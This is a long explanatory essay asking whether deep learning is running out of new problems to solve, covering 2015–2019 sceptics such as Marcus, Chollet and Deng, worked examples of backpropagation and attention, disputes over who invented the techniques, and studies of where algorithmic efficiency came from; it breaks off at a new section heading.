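# Is deep learning running out of new kinds of problems it can solve?

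## The argument and the people who made it

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers do not write rules about ears and tails. They collect labelled pictures and run a procedure that adjusts the program, a little at a time, until it gives the right labels. The idea goes back to the 1950s, but it became the leading technique in artificial intelligence only after 2012, when faster computers and larger collections of data made it practical. Within a few years some of the people who worked on it, or wrote about it, suspected that its best period might already be ending. Their reasoning comes to this:

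1. The techniques behind the revival are few, and they are about thirty years old.
2. They produced a burst of results because many problems were waiting for them.
3. Gains are now shrinking, and researchers are solving fewer new kinds of problems.
4. Therefore progress will level off unless someone invents something new.

Different people supplied different parts of this between 2015 and 2019, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

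### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation arranged as layers of simple units. James Somers, a writer and programmer, explained one in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) with the example of a program that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. For a black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, the bottom layer has 10,000 units, one for each pixel, and each unit holds a number for its pixel's brightness. Those units connect to a layer of a few thousand more, that layer connects to another, and so on up to a top layer of two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the lower unit affects the upper one. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Connecting each of 10,000 units to each unit in a layer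 of 2,000 takes 20 million weights.

The training data are the examples, in this case labeled pictures. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. For each picture, the error is the gap between the numbers the top units produce and the numbers they should produce. A procedure called backpropagation works down from the top layer and computes how much each weight contributed to that error. Another, called gradient descent, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of pictures, the answers are mostly right.

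Getting the training pictures right is of little use in itself, since someone has already labelled them. Researchers therefore keep a separate test set, and the "error rate" they report is usually the share of test items that a system gets wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, scored so that different systems can be compared. The most important one here is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat the best existing systems on it with a network of 60 million parameters. Gary Marcus writes in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the network had learned from roughly a million examples in about a thousand categories.

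A benchmark's test set normally resembles its training set, so a good score doesn't guarantee good performance in conditions that differ from both. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also ran Uber's AI laboratory, made this point in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, an Edge interview from about the beginning of 2016. His example was a driverless car that learns among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto and then has to drive in New York.

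### What the conclusion depends on

The third premise combines two claims, one of which can be true without the other. The first is about diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort, data or computing power yields a smaller gain on a given task. The second is about new kinds of problems, meaning problems that no earlier system solved usefully and that needed a new source of data, a new training signal or a new sort of output. Cutting an image classifier's error from 5% to 4% improves the score on an old problem. Learning to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game's score in place of labels, was a new kind of problem when DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, solved it. Progress on an old problem such as speech recognition may be nearly finished in the same year that deep learning begins to work on a problem nobody had thought of trying.

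The argument has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that the tasks deep learning transformed after 2012 are nearly used up, and anyone who keeps working on them should expect small rewards. The strong version is that deep learning's methods cannot reach the kinds of problems that remain. Only the strong version leads naturally to a plateau, a lasting period in which deep learning solves few or no new kinds of problems. The modest version is compatible with a plateau, but also with researchers moving on to other things.

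Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the supply of waiting problems is also more or less fixed. A new data set or a cheaper chip can make a hopeless problem feasible without any change of technique, and the burst will continue if this happens often enough. None of the people discussed below argued at any length that the supply is fixed, though several seem to have assumed it.

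The argument's exception for "something new" could protect it from almost any later success. Whether it does depends heavily on how big a change must be to count as new. The narrow toolkit includes only the techniques in use by about 2012 to 2015, while the wide toolkit includes any large network that learns by gradient descent. A success that depended on a later network design would therefore count as new under the narrow definition, but as a product of the old method under the wide one.

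### An old technique meets new data

Marcus put the first two premises together in the Edge interview. People commonly gave three causes for the excitement about AI: huge computers, big data and new algorithms. Marcus accepted the first two and rejected the third. He said the algorithms had been around since the 1980s and were in some ways variations on one from the 1950s. They had become profitable because companies now had enough data and large enough machines. He acknowledged that researchers had found many small technical tricks for training networks with more layers, and that these added up to a major advance, but he would not call them a fundamental insight.

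Li Deng, who led research on deep learning at Microsoft, explained the same events differently. In *Recent Advances in Deep Learning at Microsoft*, the abstract of a talk to two engineering societies, he attributed the company's successes to large data sets, powerful graphics chips, and innovations in architectures and algorithms. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new algorithm. But it also matters because, if the accumulated tricks were a real cause of the burst, the stock of techniques was still growing in the years when it was supposed to be running out.

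Somers came closest to stating the whole argument. In September 2017, he traced the field's success to one 1986 paper, in which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with many layers. It took another 26 years for computers to become fast enough to put the discovery to effective use. Somers reasoned that AI at the time was deep learning and deep learning was backpropagation, so what the public took for the beginning of a revolution might be its end. He asked whether researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop", and said that if so, progress might plateau.

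Somers attached a condition to that question, and his evidence was mostly a list of things that networks did badly. A captioning program that could correctly describe a pile of doughnuts described a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy with a baseball bat. A network might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs where a two-year-old needs one. Hinton also complained to Somers that most conferences presented minor variations on existing work. This evidence shows that the systems of 2017 had serious faults, but to show that they were improving more slowly than before, one would need to compare those faults with the faults of 2014.

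The history in the article also counts against the inference from age. Backpropagation was already 26 years old when the burst began, and for most of that time it had seemed like mathematics with few uses. If a technique can go largely unused for that long and then transform a field because hardware has improved, its age is a poor guide to how much more it can do. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, drew encouragement from the same history. He told Somers that his own group's ideas, which did not yet work in practice, might face a similar wait.

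### The easy gains in speech and images

Deng had made the modest case two years earlier. In July 2015 The Next Platform, a trade publication on large-scale computing, reported a talk in which he went through the field task by task. In speech recognition, he was "very confident that all the low-hanging fruit has been taken". Three or four years before, he said, a researcher could load data onto one graphics chip, make a small change to the training and get a huge gain, but now the conferences were full of beautiful work that gained very little. He said most of the easy gains in image recognition had gone too. The error rate had just dropped to 4.7%, close to human performance, and he expected more data and computing power to lower it only a little further.

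He still saw easy gains in the analysis of business data, about which he could not say much. He also thought small data sets could yield large gains, though older machine learning methods might produce much of that improvement. He therefore advised doctoral students to enter the field, which had plenty of small and difficult steps left for them, and start-ups to stay out unless they could "find some good application to use the technology, not the technology itself".

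Deng's claim covered only particular tasks and the next couple of years. He did not say that the methods had reached their limit, and the advice to start-ups makes sense only if there were still good applications to find. It was the reporter who concluded from the talk that opportunities for ground-breaking work in machine learning were now minimal. Deng was well placed to judge progress on speech and images, and there is no reason to doubt his account of how hard each further gain had become.

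François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the widely used neural-network library Keras, made much the same observation on 18 December 2017. He wrote that the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017 for most of the problems where deep learning had brought transformational improvements, naming vision and speech. Marcus quoted the remark at the head of his paper a few weeks later. By itself, the remark is the modest version of the argument, because it concerns only problems on which deep learning had already succeeded.

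By August 2019, the impression of a slowdown had reached people working on AI safety. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) that he thought progress was slower than in 2012 and 2013, and that deep learning was producing fewer big achievements. He said more of the interesting advances now came from moving to different domains. He meant deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, as opposed to supervised learning, in which it learns from examples labeled with the correct answers.

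Gleave did not think researchers had finished with supervised learning, so their move to other areas was not necessarily good news. He pointed out that networks beat people on ImageNet but not on ordinary photographs taken with a phone. Yet his observation about domains fits awkwardly with the second half of premise 3. If the interesting results were coming from new areas, then deep learning was still solving new kinds of problems, and work had slowed on the old ones. Gleave's own doubts about the new areas concerned computing power. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the computer games StarCraft II and Dota 2, had needed enormous amounts of it, and he could not see how to extend them to much more complicated settings without vastly more computing power or some major insight.

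### The stronger claim

Chollet also held the strong version, and had published it seven months before his remark about diminishing returns. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a Keras Blog post from May 2017, he called the range of possible applications "nearly infinite" and expected them to change essentially every industry. He then argued that many more applications were completely out of reach. Deep learning could not handle any tasks that required reasoning or long-term planning, "no matter how much data you throw at them".

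Chollet wrote that one could not train a deep learning model to read a description of a software product and produce the code, even with hundreds of thousands or millions of such descriptions, each paired with code that engineers had written to meet it. He reasoned that a network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations from inputs to outputs, and that most programs either cannot be expressed this way at a practical size or can be, but only in a form that training would never find. He thought more layers and more data would ease the difficulty only superficially. Chollet was therefore optimistic about the use of existing methods and, without contradiction, pessimistic about the range of problems they could solve.

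Marcus's paper of January 2018 is the best-known statement of the strong version. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", which he had anticipated in a 2012 magazine article. He listed ten limits and traced most of them to a failure to generalise beyond the training data. He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver, but he argued that the field also needed other tools, including the rule-based programs of earlier AI research. He worried most that researchers would stay with a class of models that yielded easy results and neglect riskier ideas that might lead further.

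The wall stood between deep learning and artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a human-like flexibility in unfamiliar problems. A method could permanently fall short of that distant target and still solve a new kind of problem every year for decades, so the paper supports the fourth step of the argument less directly than its talk of a wall suggests. Marcus also made claims about nearer targets that do bear on a plateau, for instance that deep learning had little to offer problems of everyday common sense, such as how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle.

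Readers at the time sometimes confused the two positions. On 3 January 2018, MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) summarised Marcus's ten hurdles with some sympathy and referred readers to Somers's article, as though a shortage of fresh ideas and an inherent limit on the method were the same complaint. In a reply quoted in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that Marcus barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments, such as translation, and played down others, such as ImageNet. This is a fair criticism of the paper's balance, but it doesn't refute the forecast, since Marcus could accept every past success and still expect progress to stall.

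Hinton's position shows how unsettled opinion was. In August 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the technique he had done most to establish, because it depended heavily on labelled data. Marcus quoted this with approval. Somers (2025) reports in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* that by 2020 Hinton was telling the journalist Karen Hao that deep learning would be able to do everything.

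Gleave was the only one of the group to attach numbers to the strong version. He gave a 10 to 20% chance that small variants of current techniques would lead to general intelligence, so he thought the strong claim was probably true for that target. His estimate rose to between 40 and 50% if completely different algorithms were allowed, provided that a typical researcher in 2019 could understand them without much trouble. He had not expected the fairly simple learning method behind OpenAI Five to cope with Dota 2, but with enough computing power it did, and this moved him away from the strong claim. He said that perhaps no deep insight was required.

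Somers has since publicly changed his mind. In the 2025 essay, he described giving AI models the kind of programming he had trained his whole career to do, and watching them find subtle bugs and build complex new features. He had made two iPhone apps without knowing how to make one. This is very close to the task that Chollet said in 2017 was out of reach. Somers remained somewhat cautious, noting that performance had begun to level off as models got larger and that hard problems remained.

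Many problems have been solved since these warnings, including predicting how proteins fold and problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Rivka Galchen's New Yorker article on the mathematical problems is among the November 2026 picks in Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026). The question is therefore which premises failed, if any, or whether they all held and a new invention made the difference.

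## The techniques in the toolkit and how old they are

The first premise claims that the techniques behind the revival are about thirty years old and that there are few of them. Their dates are mostly a matter of record, although researchers have argued for decades about who deserves credit. Their number is harder to establish, because it depends on whether a rearrangement of old parts counts as a new technique. Judging either claim requires knowing what the techniques do.

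### What a network approximates

Deep learning uses approximation in two places, and the first is the network itself. Some rule connects the brightness of an image's 10,000 pixels to whether the image shows a hot dog. Nobody can write that rule down, but the trained network approximates it.

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks are flexible enough for this. Their result is the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance, however small. Then some network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, stays within that tolerance of f everywhere in the region. The network has the form

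F(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where n is the number of hidden units, the v, w and b are adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed S-shaped curve that each unit applies to its input. Later proofs extended the result to other curves, among them max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Ten units of that kind can trace the function x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight pieces, and the tracing is never off by more than 0.0025. With twenty units the largest error falls to a quarter of that.

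The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but its proof gives no way for training to find them. The number of units needed can be impractically large when the function has many inputs. A training set also gives the value of f only at scattered points in the region. Outside the region, the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, the ten-piece tracing of x² continues in a straight line and gives 2.9 at x = 2, where the right answer is 4. The theorem therefore does not refute Chollet, whose objection was about what training would find in a network of practical size.

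The second approximation is in the training. The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Computing it exactly requires averaging over every training example, so a million pictures require a million calculations before the first adjustment. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch instead. The batch's gradient is correct on average, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A batch of 100 pictures therefore has a tenth of the random error of a single picture and takes one ten-thousandth of the computation needed for the full million.

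*Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) traces stochastic gradient descent to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose group produced several of the techniques below, and he has written extensively about their origins. He credits Shun-Ichi Amari with proposing in 1967 that the method could train networks of many layers. Amari and a student used it to train a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, when computing cost billions of times more than it does now.

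### Backpropagation by hand

Backpropagation computes the gradient. The smallest network that shows how it works has one input, one hidden unit and one output. In this example, the input x is 2, the first weight w₁ is 0.5, the second weight w₂ is 1, and the target, the answer the network should give, is 3.

The calculation first runs forwards. The hidden unit's value h is max(0, w₁x) = max(0, 1) = 1, and the output y is w₂h = 1. The loss, which measures the error, is half the squared difference between output and target, ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

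Then it runs backwards:

- The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − 3 = −2, so a slightly larger output would reduce the loss.
- The output changes with w₂ at a rate of h = 1. The gradient for w₂ is therefore −2 × 1 = −2.
- The output changes with h at a rate of w₂ = 1, so the loss changes with h at a rate of −2 × 1 = −2.
- The hidden unit changes with w₁ at a rate of x = 2. The gradient for w₁ is therefore −2 × 2 = −4.

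Gradient descent now moves each weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and w₂ from 1 to 1.2. The hidden unit's value becomes 1.8, the output 2.16, and the loss about 0.35. A second step brings the output to 2.98 and the loss below 0.001.

Training can also get stuck. If w₁ had started at −0.5, the hidden unit's value and both gradients would have been zero, and this example could never have changed either weight.

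In a large network, backpropagation saves work at the third line of the calculation, where it computes the rate for a hidden unit once and reuses it for every weight below that unit. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to measure the effect would have taken 60 million runs per step for the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that the backward calculation takes at most a small fixed multiple of the computation in the forward one, however many weights there are. For calculations built only from sums and products, the multiple is 3 when counting multiplications. The backward pass needs the intermediate values, such as h, in reverse order, so the computer must either store them, which takes memory, or compute them again.

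Backpropagation applies to any calculation whose steps are differentiable, whether it handles pictures, speech or something else, so a designer can combine the steps in a new way and train the result by the same method. In MIT Technology Review, Somers equated deep learning with backpropagation. That is roughly true, because backpropagation underlies deep learning, but we can't learn much from it about what remains to be done.

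### Pictures, sequences and rewards

Connecting every pixel to every hidden unit is wasteful because the network has to learn what a hot dog looks like in the top left corner and then learn it again for the bottom right. A convolutional network uses one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. For example, sliding the filter (−1, 1) along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and multiplying and adding at each position, gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks the point where dark turns to light. A 5-by-5 filter has 25 weights, so a layer with a hundred such filters needs 2,500, while the fully connected layer in the hot-dog example needed 20 million. Training sets the weights, which determine the patterns the filters detect.

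Kunihiko Fukushima published this design in 1979 under the name Neocognitron. *Kunihiko Fukushima*, the Franklin Institute's citation for the science prize it gave him in 2021, calls it the first deep convolutional neural network. Fukushima did not train it by backpropagation. He used local rules that needed no labels, according to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun's team did so for images from 1989.

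Speech and text come in sequences of varying length. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and keeps a set of numbers, its state, which it recomputes at each step from the new item and the old state. Training runs backpropagation through all the steps in reverse, multiplying the error signal by some factor at each one. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow nearly 14,000-fold. Either way, the network cannot learn that a word at the start of a paragraph matters at the end.

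Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student in Munich, analysed this problem in his June 1991 thesis. According to *Five Months in Munich*, an essay on that year's work, he also proposed using connections with a weight of exactly 1.0 as a remedy. Since 1 multiplied by itself a hundred times is still 1, the signal doesn't fade. He and Schmidhuber developed the idea into long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997. An LSTM's memory cells carry their contents forward unchanged by default, and its gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves each cell. Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) notes that LSTM was the first recurrent design to win international contests, initially in reading connected handwriting.

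Some tasks supply no correct answers, only a reward that may come late. A chess program that loses on move 60 gets no information about which move was the mistake. One solution is to learn a value function V, an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given position. After the program moves from position s to position s′ and collects a reward r, it updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

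Here α is the step size and γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose V(s) is 5, the reward is 1, V(s′) is 8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target for V(s) is then 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so V(s) moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.32. Because each target depends on the estimate for the next state, the effect of a win or loss spreads back over many games to the moves that caused it. Arthur Samuel used an early version in a draughts program in the 1950s. Richard Sutton published the general method in 1988, and Christopher Watkins extended it in 1989 to the values of individual actions. When a network computes V, the quantity in square brackets replaces the usual gap between target and output, and backpropagation uses it to adjust the network's weights.

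### What researchers added between 2010 and 2015

All of this was in print by 1997, and deep networks still trained badly. The additions that followed were mostly cures for particular ailments.

The worst of these problems was slowness. Jeff Dean of Google recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that he wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training one network across 64 processors, convinced that this would make networks useful. They turned out to need about a million times more computing power. Part of that came from general improvements in computers, and part from graphics chips, which were designed to draw images but are also good at the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's computation. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung reported a nearly twentyfold speed-up in 2004, and Rajat Raina and colleagues reported one of up to 72.6 times in 2008. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, in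 Schmidhuber's group, used graphics chips to set a record on a well-known test of handwritten digits with only plain backpropagation and a deep network.

That result surprised people because the accepted way to train a deep network was to prepare it first, layer by layer, on unlabelled data. This preparation was needed partly because the usual S-shaped curve has a slope of at most 0.25, so ten layers can shrink the error signal to less than a millionth of its size. Rectified units, which Fukushima used in 1969, compute max(0, z), as in the worked example, and have a slope of exactly 1 whenever they are active. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe it as an unexpected and pleasant surprise that these units made the preparatory stage unnecessary.

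Dropout addressed overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does poorly on others. At each training step it switches off a randomly chosen share of a layer's units, often half, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. Schmidhuber regards it as a version of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990.

Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, made training more stable. When the weights in a lower layer change, the numbers reaching the layers above change in scale, so engineers had to keep each weight update small to prevent training from failing. Batch normalisation takes each unit's values across a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that 10, 20 and 30 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then learns a new scale and offset for these values. Researchers have since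 disputed the inventors' explanation of why the technique works, but not its effectiveness.

The last obstacle was that beyond a few tens of layers, adding more made networks worse. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). The slope is then 1 plus the slope of F. If F has a slope of 0.01, fifty ordinary layers reduce the signal by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, while fifty residual layers multiply it by about 1.6. Schmidhuber's group published a gated form, the Highway Network, in May 2015, and a team at Microsoft published the simpler ResNet in December. Networks with hundreds of layers became trainable. Hochreiter had used the same trick for sequences, applying it to time steps instead of layers.

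Marcus was largely right that these additions contained no fundamental insight. Each removed an obstacle to training the kind of network people already wanted to train. The field's leaders do not claim otherwise. Bengio and his co-authors write that the 2012 ImageNet winner contained a few novelties but was basically the sort of convolutional network that LeCun had been developing for years. But Deng was also right to count innovations among the causes of the burst, because without rectified units and residual connections, deep networks would have failed to learn even with more computing power.

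The toolkit also includes software, which gets less attention. Theano in 2010, and later TensorFlow and PyTorch, automated the backward pass for any network a researcher could describe. Before that, researchers had to derive the gradients for a new kind of layer by hand. Afterwards they could test an idea in an afternoon, which probably did more than any single trick to increase the number of new combinations people tried.

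### Who invented what

Somers's article, like most popular accounts, begins the history of backpropagation with the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. Schmidhuber has campaigned against this version for years. By his account, Seppo Linnainmaa published backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982, extending ideas from his 1974 thesis. In Schmidhuber's telling, Rumelhart's group then demonstrated a known method on computers a thousand times cheaper than those of 1970.

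Griewank reports that Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, had the idea one afternoon in a Copenhagen park and used it to estimate how small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Linnainmaa was not thinking about learning, but the mathematics is the same, since both problems involve finding how a slight change at an early step affects the final number. He wrote his thesis in Finnish, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients. *Who invented backpropagation?*, a mailing-list post that argues for his priority, concedes that the thesis did not mention neural networks. Griewank adds that a chemical engineer had used the method about five years earlier, and that he himself rediscovered it in 1987.

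*Backstory of backpropagation*, an essay on Yuxi Liu's website, divides the credit for backpropagation sensibly. It gives Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity", because almost nobody cited his thesis before the 2010s. It gives Werbos both, and Rumelhart, who reinvented the method in 1982, paternity alone. Rumelhart took much the same view in a 1995 interview, saying that there had been at least three independent discoveries, that he had known nothing of Werbos's work, and that his group's contribution was to see what one could do with the method.

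That contribution was considerable, judging by how many capable people missed it. Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on networks already contained residual connections, recurrent layers and the phrase "back-propagating", yet he never trained a network by gradient descent. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years trying to train two layers, but their units jumped from 0 to 1, which left no slope for gradient descent to follow. When Rumelhart showed Hinton the procedure, Hinton argued that it would not work and studied another kind of network for more than a year.

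The dispute over credit for convolution is milder. Fukushima designed the architecture, and Waibel and LeCun used the training method that made it useful. Schmidhuber has extended the argument to other inventions, most recently in *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), and he acknowledges that his histories give prominence to his own team. His publication dates are useful, but his claims that one system "is" a version of another need more caution, because they depend on which differences one ignores and often favour work done in Munich in 1991.

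Who wins these disputes hardly matters for the first premise. If Schmidhuber is right, backpropagation was 47 years old when Somers called it thirty, and the toolkit is older than the sceptics supposed. But the disputes also show that publishing a technique isn't enough to add it to the toolkit. Someone also has to be able to make it work on a problem that matters, and Rosenblatt's residual connections were of no use to anyone in 1962.

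### The Transformer

Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published a network design called the Transformer in June 2017, three months before Somers asked whether backpropagation had been exhausted. The Transformer now underlies nearly all large language models and is the hardest technique to classify.

A recurrent network takes in a sentence word by word, so whatever it needs from the first word has to survive every step in between. A Transformer connects each word directly to every other through an operation called attention. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It obtains them by multiplying the word's own numbers by three tables of learned weights. It then scores one word's query against another word's key by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The output for a word is an average of all the values, in which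 words with high scores count for more:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

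Suppose a network is computing its output for "it" in the sentence "The cat left the mat because it was wet", using only the words "mat" and "cat". If the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), the key for "mat" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "cat" is (1, −1, 1, −1), the scores are 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the value for "mat" is 10 and the value for "cat" is 20, the output is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20, or about 11.2, which comes mostly from "mat". In a real model the values are long lists, and training determines all the numbers.

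A passage of 1,000 words requires a million such scores, which takes a lot of computation. But a computer can calculate them all at once, as one large matrix multiplication, whereas a recurrent network must process words one at a time. Attention does not account for word order, so designers add information about each word's position. A full Transformer layer also contains an ordinary two-layer network, residual connections and a form of normalisation.

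Nearly every part of this existed before, so someone could call it a rearrangement. Products, sums and averages are as old as arithmetic, residual connections date from 2015 at the latest, and the training method is backpropagation. Translation systems had used attention since 2014 to aid recurrent networks. Bengio and colleagues rate the invention highly but acknowledge that multiplying one part of a network's activity by another is an old idea.

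Schmidhuber goes further and says that he published Transformers with "linearized self-attention" in March 1991. A little algebra shows how his design resembles a standard Transformer and how it differs. Without the softmax and the scaling, the output for a query q is (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …, which equals (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query. It is a table of fixed size to which each new word adds one term, and a network that keeps such a table as a running memory is essentially his 1991 design. With the softmax, this regrouping fails because the weight on each word depends on the scores of all the others. A standard Transformer therefore has to keep every key and value, so its memory grows with the text.

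Those who call the Transformer a new tool focus on what it does. In an ordinary network, weights fixed after training determine how much each input contributes, whereas attention computes this from the inputs for each sentence. Bengio and colleagues call this a "transformative addition to the neural net toolbox", because a network can now select which inputs to operate on and can handle sets and graphs as well as fixed lists. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, also displaced recurrent networks within a few years, which older forms of attention had not done.

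Every invention builds on earlier ones, so tracing these techniques back to older work can't settle the question. A more informative question is whether the 2015 toolkit would have produced the same results with more computing power alone.

### Which inventions made training cheaper

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues came close to testing that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and asked which methods were responsible.

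First they took a small, modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, together saved a factor of 7.9 at this small size. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20–30 million, and found that the gap widened with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. On their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in computing power nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. They also built a Transformer with four of its main components returned to roughly their 2017 form.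 It improved with size almost as fast as the modern one, so the Transformer's faster improvement came mostly from the original design, not from later refinements.

They then extended the curves to the computing budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing a budget between a bigger network and more training text, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, saves a further factor of 3.7. With other changes included, the total saving is a factor of 3,360. Because such savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measure shares on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the two changes together for 88%. The gap between their total and the earlier estimate, a factor of about 6.5, remains unexplained.

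The figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, complains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that they rest on a heroic extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets in question. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 under one method and from 17 to 2.16 million under another. They also had little earlier work to guide them in tuning the LSTMs, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variant, which is the finding relevant to the premise.

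Data may have mattered more than any recent change of design. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the recipes were Transformers, so the result agrees with Gundlach's finding that refinements since 2017 have added little efficiency. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot measure.

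Circumstances may also partly explain why the gains are concentrated in one design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because their computing budgets were growing. With flat budgets, they might have looked for and found methods that work well in small networks. If so, the short list of important inventions reflects where researchers searched and is poor evidence of how many there were to find.

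These studies support the claim that the techniques are few. For language models they undermine the claim about age, because the most valuable technique on the list dates from 2017. They also allow a rough estimate of how far the 2015 toolkit would have fallen behind. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a factor of 352 is a little over four years' growth. An LSTM with a 2023 budget would then have performed about as well as a Transformer with a 2019 budget. That handicap is serious and grows with scale, but it would have slowed progress rather than stopped it. The true delay would probably have been longer, because the comparison counts only arithmetic operations, and an LSTM, which processes one word at a time, makes poor use of chips that perform thousands of operations at once.

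### The narrow toolkit and the wide one

The narrow toolkit stops at about 2015 and contains backpropagation, stochastic gradient descent, convolutional and recurrent networks, value learning, and the tricks that made deep networks trainable. Under this definition the first premise is close to true, because there are about a dozen techniques, the central ones appeared between 1951 and 1997, and even the late additions have recognisable forerunners. But this definition excludes the Transformer. The sceptics' conclusion allows an exception for something new, and the Transformer met that exception before most of them had stated the conclusion.

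The wide toolkit includes the Transformer and most designs that anyone is likely to propose in the near future. The premise is again true, since the toolkit is essentially one old method, but it no longer suggests that anything is running out. The toolkit now includes every differentiable design, even those nobody has thought of yet, so it is not small in the sense the argument depends on. Under this definition, only a method that learned in some other way, such as by evolving programs without gradients, would count as new.

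The argument is most persuasive when the definition of deep learning changes partway through. Deep learning is a single old technique only under a wide definition, and it has used up its easy problems only under a narrow one, limited to what convolutional and recurrent networks had done by 2017. If the narrow definition is kept throughout, the argument is a forecast about tools that researchers had already begun to replace. The wide definition requires separate evidence that gradient descent has stopped making new kinds of problems solvable, because the dates when techniques were invented don't show this.

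## New kinds of problem and the burst of 2012 to 2016

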